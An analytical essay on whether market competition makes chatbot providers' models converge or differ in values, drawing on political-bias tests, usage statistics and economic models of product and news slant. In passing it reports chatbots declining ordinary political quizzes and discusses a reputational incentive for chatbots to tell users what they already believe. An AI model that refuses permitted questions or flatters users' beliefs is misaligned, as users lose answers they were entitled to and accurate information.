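# Does competition between chatbot companies make their models' values differ or converge?

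## What it means for competing chatbots to converge or differ

A general-purpose chatbot is a program that answers questions and does written work on almost any subject. It runs on a large language model, which a company trains first to predict text and then to act as an assistant. OpenAI sells ChatGPT, Google sells Gemini, Anthropic sells Claude, xAI sells Grok, and the Chinese firm DeepSeek offers a chatbot under its own name. Each company considers its rivals when it chooses how its model treats questions on which people disagree. Competition might lead the companies to choose different answers, so that each serves its own public, or to choose the same answer. It might also make their models differ on some traits and converge on others.

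Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and several rivals on political questions for the Washington Post. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro both argued against the death penalty, which a majority of Americans have supported for decades. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro set out both sides in 93% of its answers across the test.

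GPT-5.5, from an American company, and DeepSeek, from a Chinese one, thus ended up on the same side, while Gemini, from a second American company, mostly avoided taking one. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that answers with only a right-leaning argument made up 3% of GPT-5.5's total and 7% of DeepSeek's, and that Gemini gave none. The three models were therefore similar in how rarely they gave one-sided conservative answers, but Gemini gave two-sided answers far more often than the other two.

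The test was small. GPT-5.5's 3% was a single answer, which implies about thirty questions. Schaul capped answers at 30 words, which left little room to present a second side, and a reporter scored them. Models are also replaced quickly, and OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol by July 2026.

### Where a chatbot's behaviour comes from

A company first pre-trains its model by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it better predicts each next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web. Nobody picks a political position at this stage, but the mix of text makes the model more likely to express some positions than others. Rival companies draw on much of the same public text, which is one reason to expect their models to start out similar.

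Post-training then shapes the model's manner, refusals and expressed values. In one common method, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the company trains its model towards the preferred ones. The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* (2026), a partisan outlet's summary of the same test, reports the Post's view that bias can enter at both stages, through the web text and the workers who fine-tune the model. It also quotes Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher, who says most political questions have no known true answer, so any reply has to add values to the facts. If Hall is right, a company can choose which values its post-training adds, but it can hardly avoid adding some.

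Some providers also write a model specification, a document that describes how they want their models to behave. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. A specification affects a model's answers only as far as the training follows it, so two companies could publish nearly identical specifications and still release models that differ.

The remaining layers are outside the weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider or a business customer places before the user's first message. The provider can rewrite it in an afternoon without any training. The product adds web search, filters, memory of earlier conversations, and advertising. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, observes that customers often buy an assembled service like this rather than the weights alone. Some companies, including DeepSeek, publish their weights.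 A user who runs one of these "open-weight" models on a private machine gets the trained model without the provider's product.

Someone who tests a chatbot from outside sees only the final answer and can seldom tell which layer produced it. In Schaul's test, for example, Grok gave exclusively left-leaning answers more often than exclusively right-leaning ones, but on trans rights it gave only the right-leaning side, which matches the public stance of xAI's owner, Elon Musk. The Decoder attributes the general pattern to training data shared with other chatbots, or to training on their outputs, and the exception to deliberate intervention. Both guesses are reasonable, but post-training examples, a line in the system prompt or a search tool that ranks some sources above others could each have produced the answer on trans rights.

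### Distance, slant and accuracy

A provider is a company that trains a chatbot model and sells or gives away access to it. Homogeneity is similarity between providers' models at one moment, whatever caused it. Convergence is a fall over time in the distance between providers' models on a stated measure. The measure must be stated because models can converge on one trait while drifting apart on another.

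Economists distinguish vertical differentiation, meaning differences in quality that nearly all users rank the same way, such as accuracy, from horizontal differentiation, meaning differences that users rank according to taste, such as tone or political slant. Studies of horizontal differentiation usually start from Harold Hotelling's model, in which two sellers choose positions along a line. People in the industry who say that all chatbots are becoming the same generally mean quality. In *The AI Arms Race*, Seitz (2025) wrote that model quality was converging and features were growing more alike, but also noted that many people in Silicon Valley preferred Claude's conversational style. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) shows that many models matched or passed OpenAI's GPT-4 on a standard test of knowledge by the autumn of 2024. Neither observation bears on values,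 because equally accurate models can still differ on questions such as the death penalty.

Slant is a systematic lean of a model's answers towards one side of a contested question. Three imaginary models on a scale from −5 (far left) to 5 (far right) can show how slant relates to distance, measured here as the average gap across the three possible pairs.

| Positions of the three models | Average position | Average gap between pairs |
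|---|---|---|
| −4, −3, −2 | −3 | 1.3 |
| −4, 0, 4 | 0 | 5.3 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1.3 |

The models at −4, −3 and −2 are close together and all lean left. Those at −4, 0 and 4 are far apart and average out to 0, though two of the three have a strong slant. If a market moves from the second row to the first, the average gap between models falls by three quarters, which is convergence on any definition, but the average position moves three points away from the centre. A market that moves from the first row to the third loses most of its slant without converging, because all three models shift by the same amount.

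Researchers can disagree about where to put the zero point on a political scale. On the death penalty, a model at the midpoint of American opinion would lean towards support, while a model that gives each side equal space would not lean at all. Refusals are even harder to place because they have no position on the scale. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, and Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer. Studies can report different distances for the same models depending on whether they drop refusals or score them as zero.

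Variety among chatbots also does not ensure accuracy. Researchers at Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) adds that the biased answers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's leaned mostly right. Grok widened the range of views but also made the most errors, in nearly 52% of its answers. A user who turns to a differently slanted chatbot for balance may therefore get more errors, though one product does not prove that dissenting models are less accurate in general.

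### Three separate questions

Whether competition is making chatbots converge involves three questions that need different evidence. The first is how alike the models are now, which a single round of testing can answer for the traits it covers. The second is whether they are becoming more alike, which requires asking successive generations of models the same questions in the same way. The third is whether competition is the cause, which even a perfect record of shrinking differences would not establish.

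Schaul's test addresses the first question. Brookings comes closer to addressing the second, because the researchers looked for change as politics in Washington shifted. They found little except in Grok. That result is stronger evidence about the chatbots that answered the quizzes than about the two that kept refusing.

Several causes other than competition could make models alike, or keep them apart:

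- **Shared data.** Models that learn from the same web text may lean the same way before any company has made a commercial decision. The resemblance should then appear in models straight out of pre-training, and in models from universities or public bodies that have no customers to win.
- **Copying.** A developer can train a model on a rival's outputs, a practice called distillation, and pick up the rival's habits along with its skills.
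- **Law.** Schaul mentions an executive order from President Trump that says AI models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". If several providers changed their answers after such an order, they might be converging on what a government wants, with users playing no part.
- **Owners' wishes.** An owner may want a model to hold certain views whether or not they sell. Grok's answer on trans rights could be an instance, but it could also be a bid for conservative users, and the answer alone cannot settle which.

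To isolate the effect of competition, a researcher would compare a chatbot's behaviour before and after a rival enters the market, and include a comparison group that the rival did not affect. Suppose a right-leaning chatbot enters country A but not country B. On a left–right scale, an established provider's answers move from −3 to −1 in A and from −3 to −2 in B. The one-point shift common to both countries must have another cause, but the rival's entry could explain the extra point in A, provided that the answers would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries. This design would not work if the provider served the same model everywhere. The researcher would then have to compare topics on which the newcomer sets itself apart with topics on which it does not. The evidence that competition caused the change would be stronger if the providers that lost the most users also changed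 the most.

A study of values could use the dates when competitors released new models. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, at prices far below those of American rivals, and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, at prices near theirs. Taboga compares how share prices moved around the two releases but does not attribute the movements to them, because both periods included earnings seasons and one included a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Overlapping events would also complicate a study of values. In addition, both companies presented their models as open, which makes them easier for rivals to copy, so if models gave similar answers afterwards, the cause could be either copying or competition.

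There is better evidence that rivalry changes what providers work on. In early December 2025, shortly after Google launched Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declared an internal "code red". Clubic's *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA* (2026) reports that the company paused several projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT's speed and reliability, which are vertical traits. There is no sign in this episode that OpenAI changed its model's values in response.

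### The market in 2026

If one provider served nearly everyone, there would be little competition. Asoni and colleagues argued in mid-2025 that no single firm had taken over the market for three reasons: one person's use of a chatbot does little to raise its value to others, user data do not yet improve models the way they improve search engines, and models cost enough to run that newcomers can compete on price. They added that products which personalise answers from users' data could make the market more likely to concentrate around one firm. Three of the four authors had advised technology firms on competition matters. The fourth, Farronato, sat on an advisory council at Anthropic by the time the paper came out, though the research predates that role.

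How far ChatGPT leads depends on what one counts. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) and Ipsos (2026), working with the research group Epoch AI, provide first-hand surveys of American adults. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) counts unique users across apps and the web, and Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* (2026) gives the report's detailed shares. Digiday's *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (2026) covers prompts typed by an opt-in panel. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports Similarweb's estimates of browser visits, and *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports a count by the marketing agency Graphite that adds mobile app sessions to web visits.

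| Measure, 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults who ever use it, February | 44% | 24% | 6% | Pew Research Center |
| US adults who used it in the past week, March | 31% | 21% | 3% | Ipsos |
| Share of unique users, May | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | Business Standard |
| Share of prompts, June | 50% | 30% | 11% | Digiday |
| Share of browser visits, September | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% | Infobae |
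| Share of web visits and app sessions, July–September | 81.4% | 5% | 6.8% | *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* |

Graphite's figure is the outlier because it includes sessions in mobile apps. ChatGPT had about 5.9 billion browser visits in September, and about 61 billion visits once Graphite added the apps. Both counts include repeat visits, so a person who opens ChatGPT ten times a day counts ten times as much as a person who opens Gemini once. Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (2026) notes that Graphite's count leaves out desktop apps and that the agency sells search-marketing services. Counting unique users better shows how many people a model reaches, and by that count ChatGPT's share fell from 65.3% in December 2024 to 46.4% in May 2026. Grok and DeepSeek each held a little over 3%.

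If the three chatbots in the numerical example have the invented positions −4, 0 and 4, in the order of the table's columns, their plain average is 0. The average is −1.7 when weighted by unique users and −3.2 when weighted by Graphite's sessions. So a market can offer a balanced range of models while most of its users get answers from one side.

Kantrowitz (2026), in *New Data*, reports that 20% of chatbot users were using at least two chatbot apps by the end of 2025, up from 5% two years earlier. Most still used only one. A chatbot's rising share of users doesn't prove that people like its values. Google, for example, builds Gemini into its search, phone and office products, where many people come across it without looking for a chatbot.

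Most providers charge more for access to more advanced models. In mid-2025 Asoni and colleagues listed Claude 3 Opus at $20 a month and OpenAI's top subscription at $200. Businesses that build on the models pay by the token, a short piece of text. According to Taboga's comparison, a million output tokens in July 2026 cost $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $50 for Claude Fable 5 and $6 for Grok 4.5. Because the model a user gets can depend on what they pay, a test of a provider's most expensive model may describe answers that its free users never see.

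Advertising pays for part of the free use. ChatGPT began showing advertisements to free users in early 2026, around the time Anthropic promoted Claude during the Super Bowl as a chatbot without them. Weeks later, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Claude rose to first place in the American App Store, Infobae reports. Users may have chosen Claude because of the refusal, because it had no advertisements, or simply because the Super Bowl campaign and the refusal had brought it a great deal of publicity.

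## Economic models of rivals' positions and the lessons of the news market

Economists have asked since the 1920s whether firms that compete for the same customers end up selling similar products. They have reached opposite answers from assumptions that look similar. The answer depends heavily on whether the firms compete on price, which matters for chatbots because so many people use them for free.

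### Two firms at equal prices

*Stability in Competition* (Hotelling, 1929) describes two shops on a street. Customers live evenly along the street and pay to carry their purchases home. Hotelling used distance to represent any quality on which tastes vary, and gave the example of two cider merchants, one selling sweeter cider than the other. For chatbots, the street could be a scale of political slant, or a scale of tone from blunt to gushing.

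Hotelling's sellers also set prices, but his main idea is easier to see when prices are equal. Suppose users are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, each picks the nearer chatbot, and firms A and B are at 0.25 and 0.75. The midpoint between the firms is 0.5, so each serves half of the users. If A moves to 0.6, the midpoint moves to (0.6 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.675, and A serves 67.5% of users. A keeps all its original users, because they are still nearer to A than to B, and gains some of B's.

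B can now do the same to A by moving just left of 0.6, which wins it nearly 60% of users. This leapfrogging stops only when both firms are at 0.5. Each then serves half of the users, and a firm that moved to 0.4 would drop to 45%.

Users are worse off when both firms move to the centre. The average user is 0.125 away from the nearest chatbot when the firms are at 0.25 and 0.75, but 0.25 away when both are at the centre. Hotelling thought the same process explained why the Republican and Democratic platforms of his day were so similar. A party can move towards its rival without losing the voters at its own extreme, because they still prefer it to the other party.

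The two firms settle on the position that has half of the users on either side, which need not be neutral. If most chatbot users lean left, two rivals charging the same price would converge on a left-leaning position.

The result also changes with the number of firms. At equal prices, three firms never settle, although Hotelling expected a third seller to set up right beside one of the first two, and later sellers to cluster as well. A firm alone at the edge of the group always gains by moving inwards, so the three could only settle all in one place, each serving a third of the users. But any one of them could then move slightly to the side and serve about half. Four firms can settle in two pairs, at 0.25 and 0.75. Each serves a quarter of the users, and none could win more than that by moving. Four chatbots might therefore offer only two different positions, with two chatbots at each.

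Hotelling also assumed that customers buy the same amount however poorly the product suits them. Smithies (1941) argued that competitors are kept apart partly by elastic demand, meaning that customers buy less as their total cost rises. Hotelling had accepted that elastic demand weakens the clustering, but he thought products would remain too similar.

Suppose users ignore any chatbot more than 0.25 away from their own taste. With the firms at 0.25 and 0.75, every user still has a chatbot within reach. If A moves to 0.6, it reaches only the users between 0.35 and 0.675, so its share falls to 32.5% instead of rising to 67.5%. A therefore gains by moving to the centre if dissatisfied users stay, but loses if they give up on chatbots.

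### When firms also set prices

d’Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling’s “Stability in Competition”*, found a mistake in Hotelling's own version, in which the sellers set prices. When two sellers stand close together, either can cut its price slightly and take the whole market, so no pair of prices is stable. If the sellers are equally far from the centre, stable prices exist only while both stay in the outer quarters of the line. Hotelling's argument that they would move together therefore breaks down before they reach the middle.

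They then changed one assumption, making the cost of a poor match rise with the square of distance. With this change, stable prices exist for every pair of positions, and the firms do best at opposite ends of the line.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a chatbot at the far end of the scale from a user's taste annoys that user as much as losing $20 a month, and chatbots cost nothing to run. Firm B stays at position 1 while firm A tries three positions. The last column is A's price multiplied by its share.

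| A's position | A's price | B's price | A's share of users | A's monthly revenue per user in the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20.00 | $20.00 | 50% | $10.00 |
| 0.25 | $16.25 | $13.75 | 54% | $8.80 |
| 0.5 | $11.67 | $8.33 | 58% | $6.81 |

A gains users as it moves towards B, as in the example with equal prices. But the move also makes the two chatbots closer substitutes, so B cuts its price to keep its users, and A has to cut its own. A loses more from the lower price than it gains from the extra users. When the firms are at opposite ends, each has users who dislike the rival's product enough to pay $20 to avoid it.

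This result assumes that each customer buys exactly one unit whatever the price, and that the two firms choose their positions first and their prices afterwards. D'Aspremont and colleagues also warned that costs that rise faster than distance do not always produce stable prices, and said they had worked out an example in which no stable prices exist.

### Several characteristics at once

Chatbots differ in many ways. Irmen and Thisse (1996), in *Competition in Multi-characteristics Spaces*, studied firms that choose a position on each of several characteristics. If one characteristic matters enough to buyers, the firms move as far apart as possible on it and match each other on the rest. That one difference is enough to soften price competition, so each firm can try to attract as many buyers as possible on the other characteristics, much as in Hotelling's street.

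If users care most about conversational style, then, rival providers might develop very different styles but the same politics, and the reverse might happen if users care most about politics. Irmen and Thisse's model does not establish which characteristic matters most for chatbots, and the answer may differ between a programmer and someone who wants company. Accuracy is not a candidate because it is a vertical trait, meaning that all users prefer more of it.

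### How well the premises fit chatbots

| Premise | Result that needs it | Chatbots in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms charge equal prices | Two firms meet at the centre | True of free use, false for businesses that pay by the token |
| Firms can undercut each other | Two firms move to opposite ends | Possible for subscriptions and tokens, but free products have no price to cut |
| Only two firms compete | Both of these | False, with at least five sizeable providers |
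| Each user picks one product | All three models | Mostly true, though a growing minority use several |
| Every user buys something | The centre and the opposite ends | Doubtful, because people can go without a chatbot |
| Users know where each firm stands | All three models | Doubtful for values, easier for tone |

Free chatbots most closely match the example with equal prices. A provider that earns money from advertisements wants as many users as possible, and it loses nothing on price when it moves towards a rival. This should draw free chatbots towards the position of the typical user. Subscriptions and business sales give providers more reason to differ, because a distinctive product can command a higher price. A company that trains the same values into all its models has to weigh these two incentives against each other.

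Two chatbots with the same subscription price could have identical values or opposite ones, so similar prices are not evidence for the first model. In the invented example, A and B both charge $20 when they are at opposite ends, because their positions mirror each other. Prices relative to costs would be better evidence, since competition between firms that sell near-identical products should push prices down to cost. Even this test is hard to apply, because a provider may sell at a loss for years to grow.

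People who use several chatbots probably give providers a reason to differ. Someone who already has ChatGPT gains little from a second chatbot that gives the same answers, so a smaller provider can attract that person by being different. But the difference need not be in values. People may use one chatbot for code and another for letters without noticing the politics of either.

### Slanted news

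Of the markets where economists have studied slanted information, news is the most similar to chatbots. In both, many people get the product for free, advertisers pay for attention, and the public disagrees on some of the questions covered.

Advertising can lead competitors to duplicate one another's products even when those products don't vary along a scale. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) cites Peter Steiner's 1952 work as an early economic analysis of entertainment broadcasting, where duplication is easy to see. Suppose that 80 of 100 listeners want pop music, 20 want classical music, and advertisers pay the same for each listener. Three stations that all play pop get about 27 listeners each. A station that switched to classical would get 20, so all three stay with pop and no station serves the classical listeners. A fourth station would get 20 listeners with either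 kind of music, and if all four played pop, a fifth would get more listeners with classical. A single owner of all the stations would have offered both kinds from the start, since a second pop station would only take listeners from the first.

By this logic, a chatbot company can profit from serving a minority position only if enough users hold it or enough rivals already compete for the majority. Unlike radio, where the number of frequencies limits the number of stations, the chatbot market is open to any company with enough money. A large group of dissatisfied users should therefore attract a provider eventually, although the cost of training a good model could delay it.

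Mullainathan and Shleifer added slant, the choice of which true details to include, to the economics of news. Suppose unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper can report growing fears of a recession and quote a critic of the government, while another reports an approaching recovery and quotes an optimistic banker, without either printing anything false.

They expressed the reader's satisfaction with a paper as a formula, which in simplified notation is:

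U = u − k·s² − h·(n − b)² − P

Here u is the basic value of getting the news, s is the slant the newspaper adds to the facts, n is the resulting report, b is the reader's prior belief, and P is the price. The weight k measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and h measures how much the reader dislikes news that contradicts that belief.

h is zero for readers who want only information. Newspapers then report the facts without slant whether or not they have rivals, and competition only lowers the price. This is roughly what economists had expected of a competitive press.

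If all readers hold the same belief and like to see it confirmed, the report that pleases them most falls between the facts and the belief. If they value accuracy and confirmation equally, it falls halfway. For example, if readers expect the economy to grow by 4% and the data point to 2%, the best-selling paper will give the impression of 3% growth. A rival has the same incentive, so competition leads to cheaper papers with a common slant.

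When readers disagree, two newspapers divide the market and slant towards opposite extremes, for much the same reason as the firms in d'Aspremont and colleagues' model. The slants offset each other, so someone who read both could get an unbiased picture. Mullainathan and Shleifer concluded that diversity among readers improves accuracy more than competition does.

If this model applied directly to chatbots, they would share a slant on subjects where nearly all users agree and differ on subjects that divide users. In The Washington Post's test, however, most of the chatbots leaned the same way on divisive subjects. This is perhaps only weak evidence against applying the model directly, because Mullainathan and Shleifer noted that their results depend on price competition, and free chatbots don't compete on price.

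The model also depends on users wanting confirmation. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, describes a survey in which Americans judged answers to contentious political questions from models released by late summer 2025. Republicans and Democrats each rated answers slanted toward their own party higher than the other party did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much better ratings to answers that seemed unslanted. If people choose chatbots the way they rated these answers, the weight h is small and providers have little reason to split the public between them. But people may be more fair-minded in a survey than when they are arguing with a chatbot at home.

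Slant can be profitable even when readers want only the truth, because they judge an unfamiliar source partly by what they already believe. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro built their 2006 paper *Media Bias and Reputation* on this idea. Suppose a user is 80% sure of some claim and thinks a new chatbot is equally likely to be reliable (always right) or useless (guessing at random). If the chatbot endorses the claim, the user should raise the probability that it is reliable from 50% to 62%. If it rejects the claim, the user should lower that probability to 29%. This is rational, but it gives a provider that wants to look reliable a reason to tell users what they expect to hear.

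This incentive weakens when users can check the answer. A programmer learns within minutes whether code runs, so a chatbot that agreed with the programmer's mistaken idea would hurt its reputation. No similar test shows whether a state should abolish the death penalty. Concern for reputation could therefore make chatbots more accurate on technical questions but more agreeable on political ones.

### Whether readers or owners decide a newspaper's slant

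Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, tested some of these ideas on American daily newspapers. From 2005 speeches in Congress, they picked the 1,000 two- and three-word phrases that best separated the parties. Republicans, for example, said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. They then counted the same phrases in 433 newspapers, which together had 74% of national daily circulation, leaving out opinion pieces where they could. Each paper's score estimates how Republican a district would be if its member of Congress spoke the way the paper wrote. The scores compare newspapers with one another, so they cannot be used to identify a neutral paper.

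To find out what readers wanted, the researchers compared zip codes within each newspaper's market. Newspapers with a more Republican slant sold relatively better in zip codes where a larger share of political donations went to Republicans. The researchers estimated, with a wide margin of error, that the average newspaper would lose about 18% of its variable profit if it moved one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant. The average newspaper's actual slant was close to the most profitable one.

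Readers' politics explained about 20% of the variation in slant between newspapers. Differences between owners explained about 4%, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Once they allowed for geography and local politics, two papers with the same owner were hardly more alike than two papers picked at random. The researchers also found no link between a paper's slant and the political donations of its owner or executives.

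The 20% figure understates the role of readers, because the measure of slant is noisy. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that noise makes up about 63% of the variation in measured slant, assuming their method works as well for newspapers as for members of Congress. If so, readers' politics account for roughly half of the real variation in slant.

Newspapers might also have shaped their readers' politics, which would produce the same correlation. To check, the researchers used church attendance, which predicts how people vote and which a local paper is unlikely to change. The estimated effect of readers on slant stayed about the same. The slant of stories from newspapers' Washington bureaus also followed the politics of readers back home, even though the reporters didn't live among them.

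The study is good evidence that newspapers followed their readers' views, but it does not show that rivalry made them do so, because a monopolist also loses money when it annoys its customers. Few of the papers had a competitor in the same city, and Gentzkow and Shapiro treated each as a local monopoly.

They also accepted that owners may matter more on particular subjects, citing research that found newspapers covered the Telecommunications Act of 1996 more favourably if their parent companies stood to gain from it. A similar exception might apply to chatbots on questions about AI regulation or the provider's own products.

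The results would have different consequences for chatbots. A newspaper in a conservative town could match the town's politics, so differences among American towns produced differences among papers. Chatbot providers sell to whole countries. If several of them want the same broad public, catering to users' tastes would lead them to the same position. The finding that owners had little influence may also not apply to chatbots. It is an average across many newspaper groups, and in a market with a handful of providers, one determined owner could account for much of the variation among models.

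### From party papers to claims of neutrality

*AI's Political Architecture*, which draws on a history by Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, recounts that early American newspapers were largely publicity tools that politicians paid for. In 1870, almost 90% of the urban dailies that covered politics still advertised their connection to a party. During the twentieth century, printing became cheaper, journalism became a profession, and newspapers began to compete on neutral facts as well as on ideology.

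From 1949, a rule called the Fairness Doctrine also legally required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Many people believe stations responded by avoiding controversy, much as some chatbots now decline political questions. The Federal Communications Commission repealed the rule in 1987, and openly partisan news returned with talk radio, cable television and later the internet.

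Newspapers competed for readers both when they were partisan and later when they claimed to be neutral, so competition alone cannot explain the change. Technology, professional standards and law also changed during the same period. A claim of neutrality doesn't prove that the reporting was neutral, since the claim can attract readers.

High fixed costs probably favour broad appeal. Newspapers want to spread the cost of their newsrooms over many readers, and Gentzkow and Shapiro drew on earlier research which found that this leads papers to cater to average tastes. The most capable AI models cost far more to develop than a local paper, so their makers have even more reason to seek a broad audience. But once a company has a model, it can post-train a second version with different politics for much less than the first one cost. A provider might therefore offer several slants, which few local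 newspapers could have afforded.

### Where chatbots differ from newspapers

A newspaper prints the same text for all its readers, and anyone can examine it. Gentzkow and Shapiro could count phrases in hundreds of newspapers because databases had archived them. Chatbot conversations are private. Rivals and researchers can question a model themselves, but they do not see the answers it gives ordinary users.

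Ordinary users have the same difficulty. In Hotelling's model, all the customers know where the shops on the street are. To compare two chatbots on the death penalty, a user would have to ask both the same question, probably more than once, because a chatbot's answers vary. Few people are likely to do this. If users cannot tell where a chatbot stands, a provider gains few of them by changing its position, and competition does less to make models' slants converge or differ. Shared training data or an owner's wishes could then determine a model's values. Published tests may restore some of the competitive pressure if users hear about them and care about the results.

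A chatbot also writes each answer for one person and can adapt it to what that person has said. Hotelling noted that a single seller could occupy several points in the market by offering different articles. A provider that adapts its answers could occupy nearly every point. Two chatbots might then share one answer for conservatives and another for liberals. A researcher who tested both models without revealing any political views would find them alike but miss the slant that each user sees.

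Mullainathan and Shleifer found balance across rival newspapers, but it helps only people who read more than one. Most chatbot users have a single app. *AI's Political Architecture* adds that people treat a chatbot more like an adviser than a broadcaster, which may leave them more open to its political cues.

Politics is also a smaller part of a chatbot's product than of a newspaper's. Many people choose a chatbot to write code or letters and only occasionally see its political views. A newspaper that departed from its readers' politics could expect to lose a good share of its profit, but a company whose chatbot had the same slant might lose almost none if the chatbot wrote working code.

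## Market models built for generative AI

In the older theories, each shop or newspaper can take any position it likes. But many people and businesses build on AI models trained by someone else, so they can differ from their rivals only as far as those models allow. Two recent papers study this kind of competition. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) concludes that competition leads people to produce more varied work with AI. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) shows that competing platforms can all adopt the same model even when this leaves users worse off.

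### Creators who share a tool

In Raghavan's theory, the competitors are creators who use AI tools to make work for an audience, such as advertisements, stories and images. Earlier experiments had found that people's work becomes more alike when they use such tools. Raghavan asked whether the similarity would last in a market that penalises it.

Each creator produces one of many possible outputs. A creator who is alone in producing output k gets its full value, d_k. If C_k creators produce it, each gets:

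U = d_k / s(C_k)

The function s equals 1 for a single creator and grows as more creators produce the same thing. Raghavan mostly uses s(C) = C^γ, where the exponent γ sets how strongly the market penalises duplication. At γ = 0, creators have no effect on one another. At γ = 1, those who produce the same thing split its value equally. As γ approaches infinity, earnings from a duplicated output fall to zero.

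Raghavan also assumes that each tool has a fixed ranking of outputs, from most to least likely. A creator can spread the probability more evenly across outputs by rewording the prompt or raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random. But the creator cannot make the tool produce a low-ranked output more often than a high-ranked one. Without a limit like this, creators could get completely different work from the same tool, and there would be no sameness to explain. Raghavan acknowledges that real tools are less rigid, since a detailed prompt or personal information can change the ranking.

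In his simplest example, two creators share a tool that can produce two outputs, worth 3 and 2, and duplicates share the value equally. If both always produce the better output, each earns 1.5. Either could then gain by sometimes producing the other one, which would earn 2. They settle at the point where each produces the better output 80% of the time, because both outputs then earn 1.8 on average. Applying the same formula to other numbers of creators gives:

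| Competing creators | How often each produces the better output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 68% |
| Very many | 60% |

Raghavan proves that the pattern is general. Neither adding a creator nor raising γ ever makes the equilibrium less varied. He uses a demanding definition of variety. One spread of outputs is at least as varied as another if, for every number k, its k most likely outputs make up no larger a share of the total than the other's k most likely outputs. Any spread that passes this test also scores at least as high on standard measures of variety such as entropy.

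Competition still produces less variety than would be best overall. Suppose the audience gains 3 if anyone produces the better output and 2 if anyone produces the other. The two creators then generate 3.6 on average at equilibrium, but would generate 3.8 if each produced the better output only 60% of the time. They don't stay at 60% because the better output would then earn its creator 2.1 and the other only 1.6. Some of that 2.1 is taken from the rival and adds nothing to the total, but a self-interested creator ignores this. Raghavan proves that competing creators always generate at least half of the greatest possible value.

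### Choosing between tools

Creators can also avoid duplication by switching tools. Suppose tool 1 reliably gives the same excellent answer, worth 10, and its other possible answers are junk. Tool 2 gives three different answers, each worth 9. A creator with no competitors picks tool 1. But if four creators compete and split the value of duplicates, one uses tool 1 and earns 10, while the other three use tool 2 and earn about 6.3 each on average. None of those three would gain by switching, because two creators on tool 1 would earn only 5 each.

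Raghavan proves that such reversals can happen, so testing each tool in isolation can pick the wrong winner. He also shows that some tools are so bad that they attract no users, however many creators compete. When there are enough creators, only a tool that ranks every output in exact order of value can keep all the users against every possible rival.

### Tests with a word game and app icons

Raghavan tested the theory with Scattergories, a game where players name something that fits a given letter and category. A player scores only if nobody else gives the same answer. For a fish that starts with S, "salmon" is correct, but other players are likely to choose it too.

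He simulated games of up to 15 players, using 25 letter-category pairs and six small open-weight models from 2024. A seventh model judged whether the answers were valid. Players could choose the temperature but not the prompt. In the main tests, players who gave the same answer shared its value, because under the official rules the equilibrium and the best joint strategy are the same.

As the number of players grew, they settled on higher temperatures, which gave more varied answers and more mistakes. Whenever the simulation had an equilibrium, the equilibrium temperature was at or below the best one for the group. Both findings match the theory.

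The ranking of the models also changed with competition. Meta's Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time when it played alone, compared with 68% for Microsoft's Phi-3.5. But with enough players, Phi-3.5 earned more, and when players could choose between the two, a clear majority chose it. Phi-3.5 had many valid answers to draw on, while Llama 3.1 usually had one good answer, and much of its variety at high temperatures consisted of wrong answers. Raghavan suggests that Meta's more extensive post-training may have narrowed Llama 3.1 to a single best answer, but he did not compare either model with its version before post-training.

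He also checked the assumption of a fixed ranking by running each of the six models with 11 prompts at three temperatures, making 198 combinations. Some prompts asked for answers that no one else would think of. A standard clustering program used only the differences in how the combinations ranked their answers, and it grouped them by model without error. Changing the model therefore changed the answers more than changing the prompt did. The two Meta models were more alike than most other pairs, which suggests that a shared developer makes models more similar.

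In a second test, players chose among four image generators to produce app icons from written descriptions, and the image closest to the real icon won. CogView4 was the best on average, but players still used the other generators too. The images became more varied as the number of players rose.

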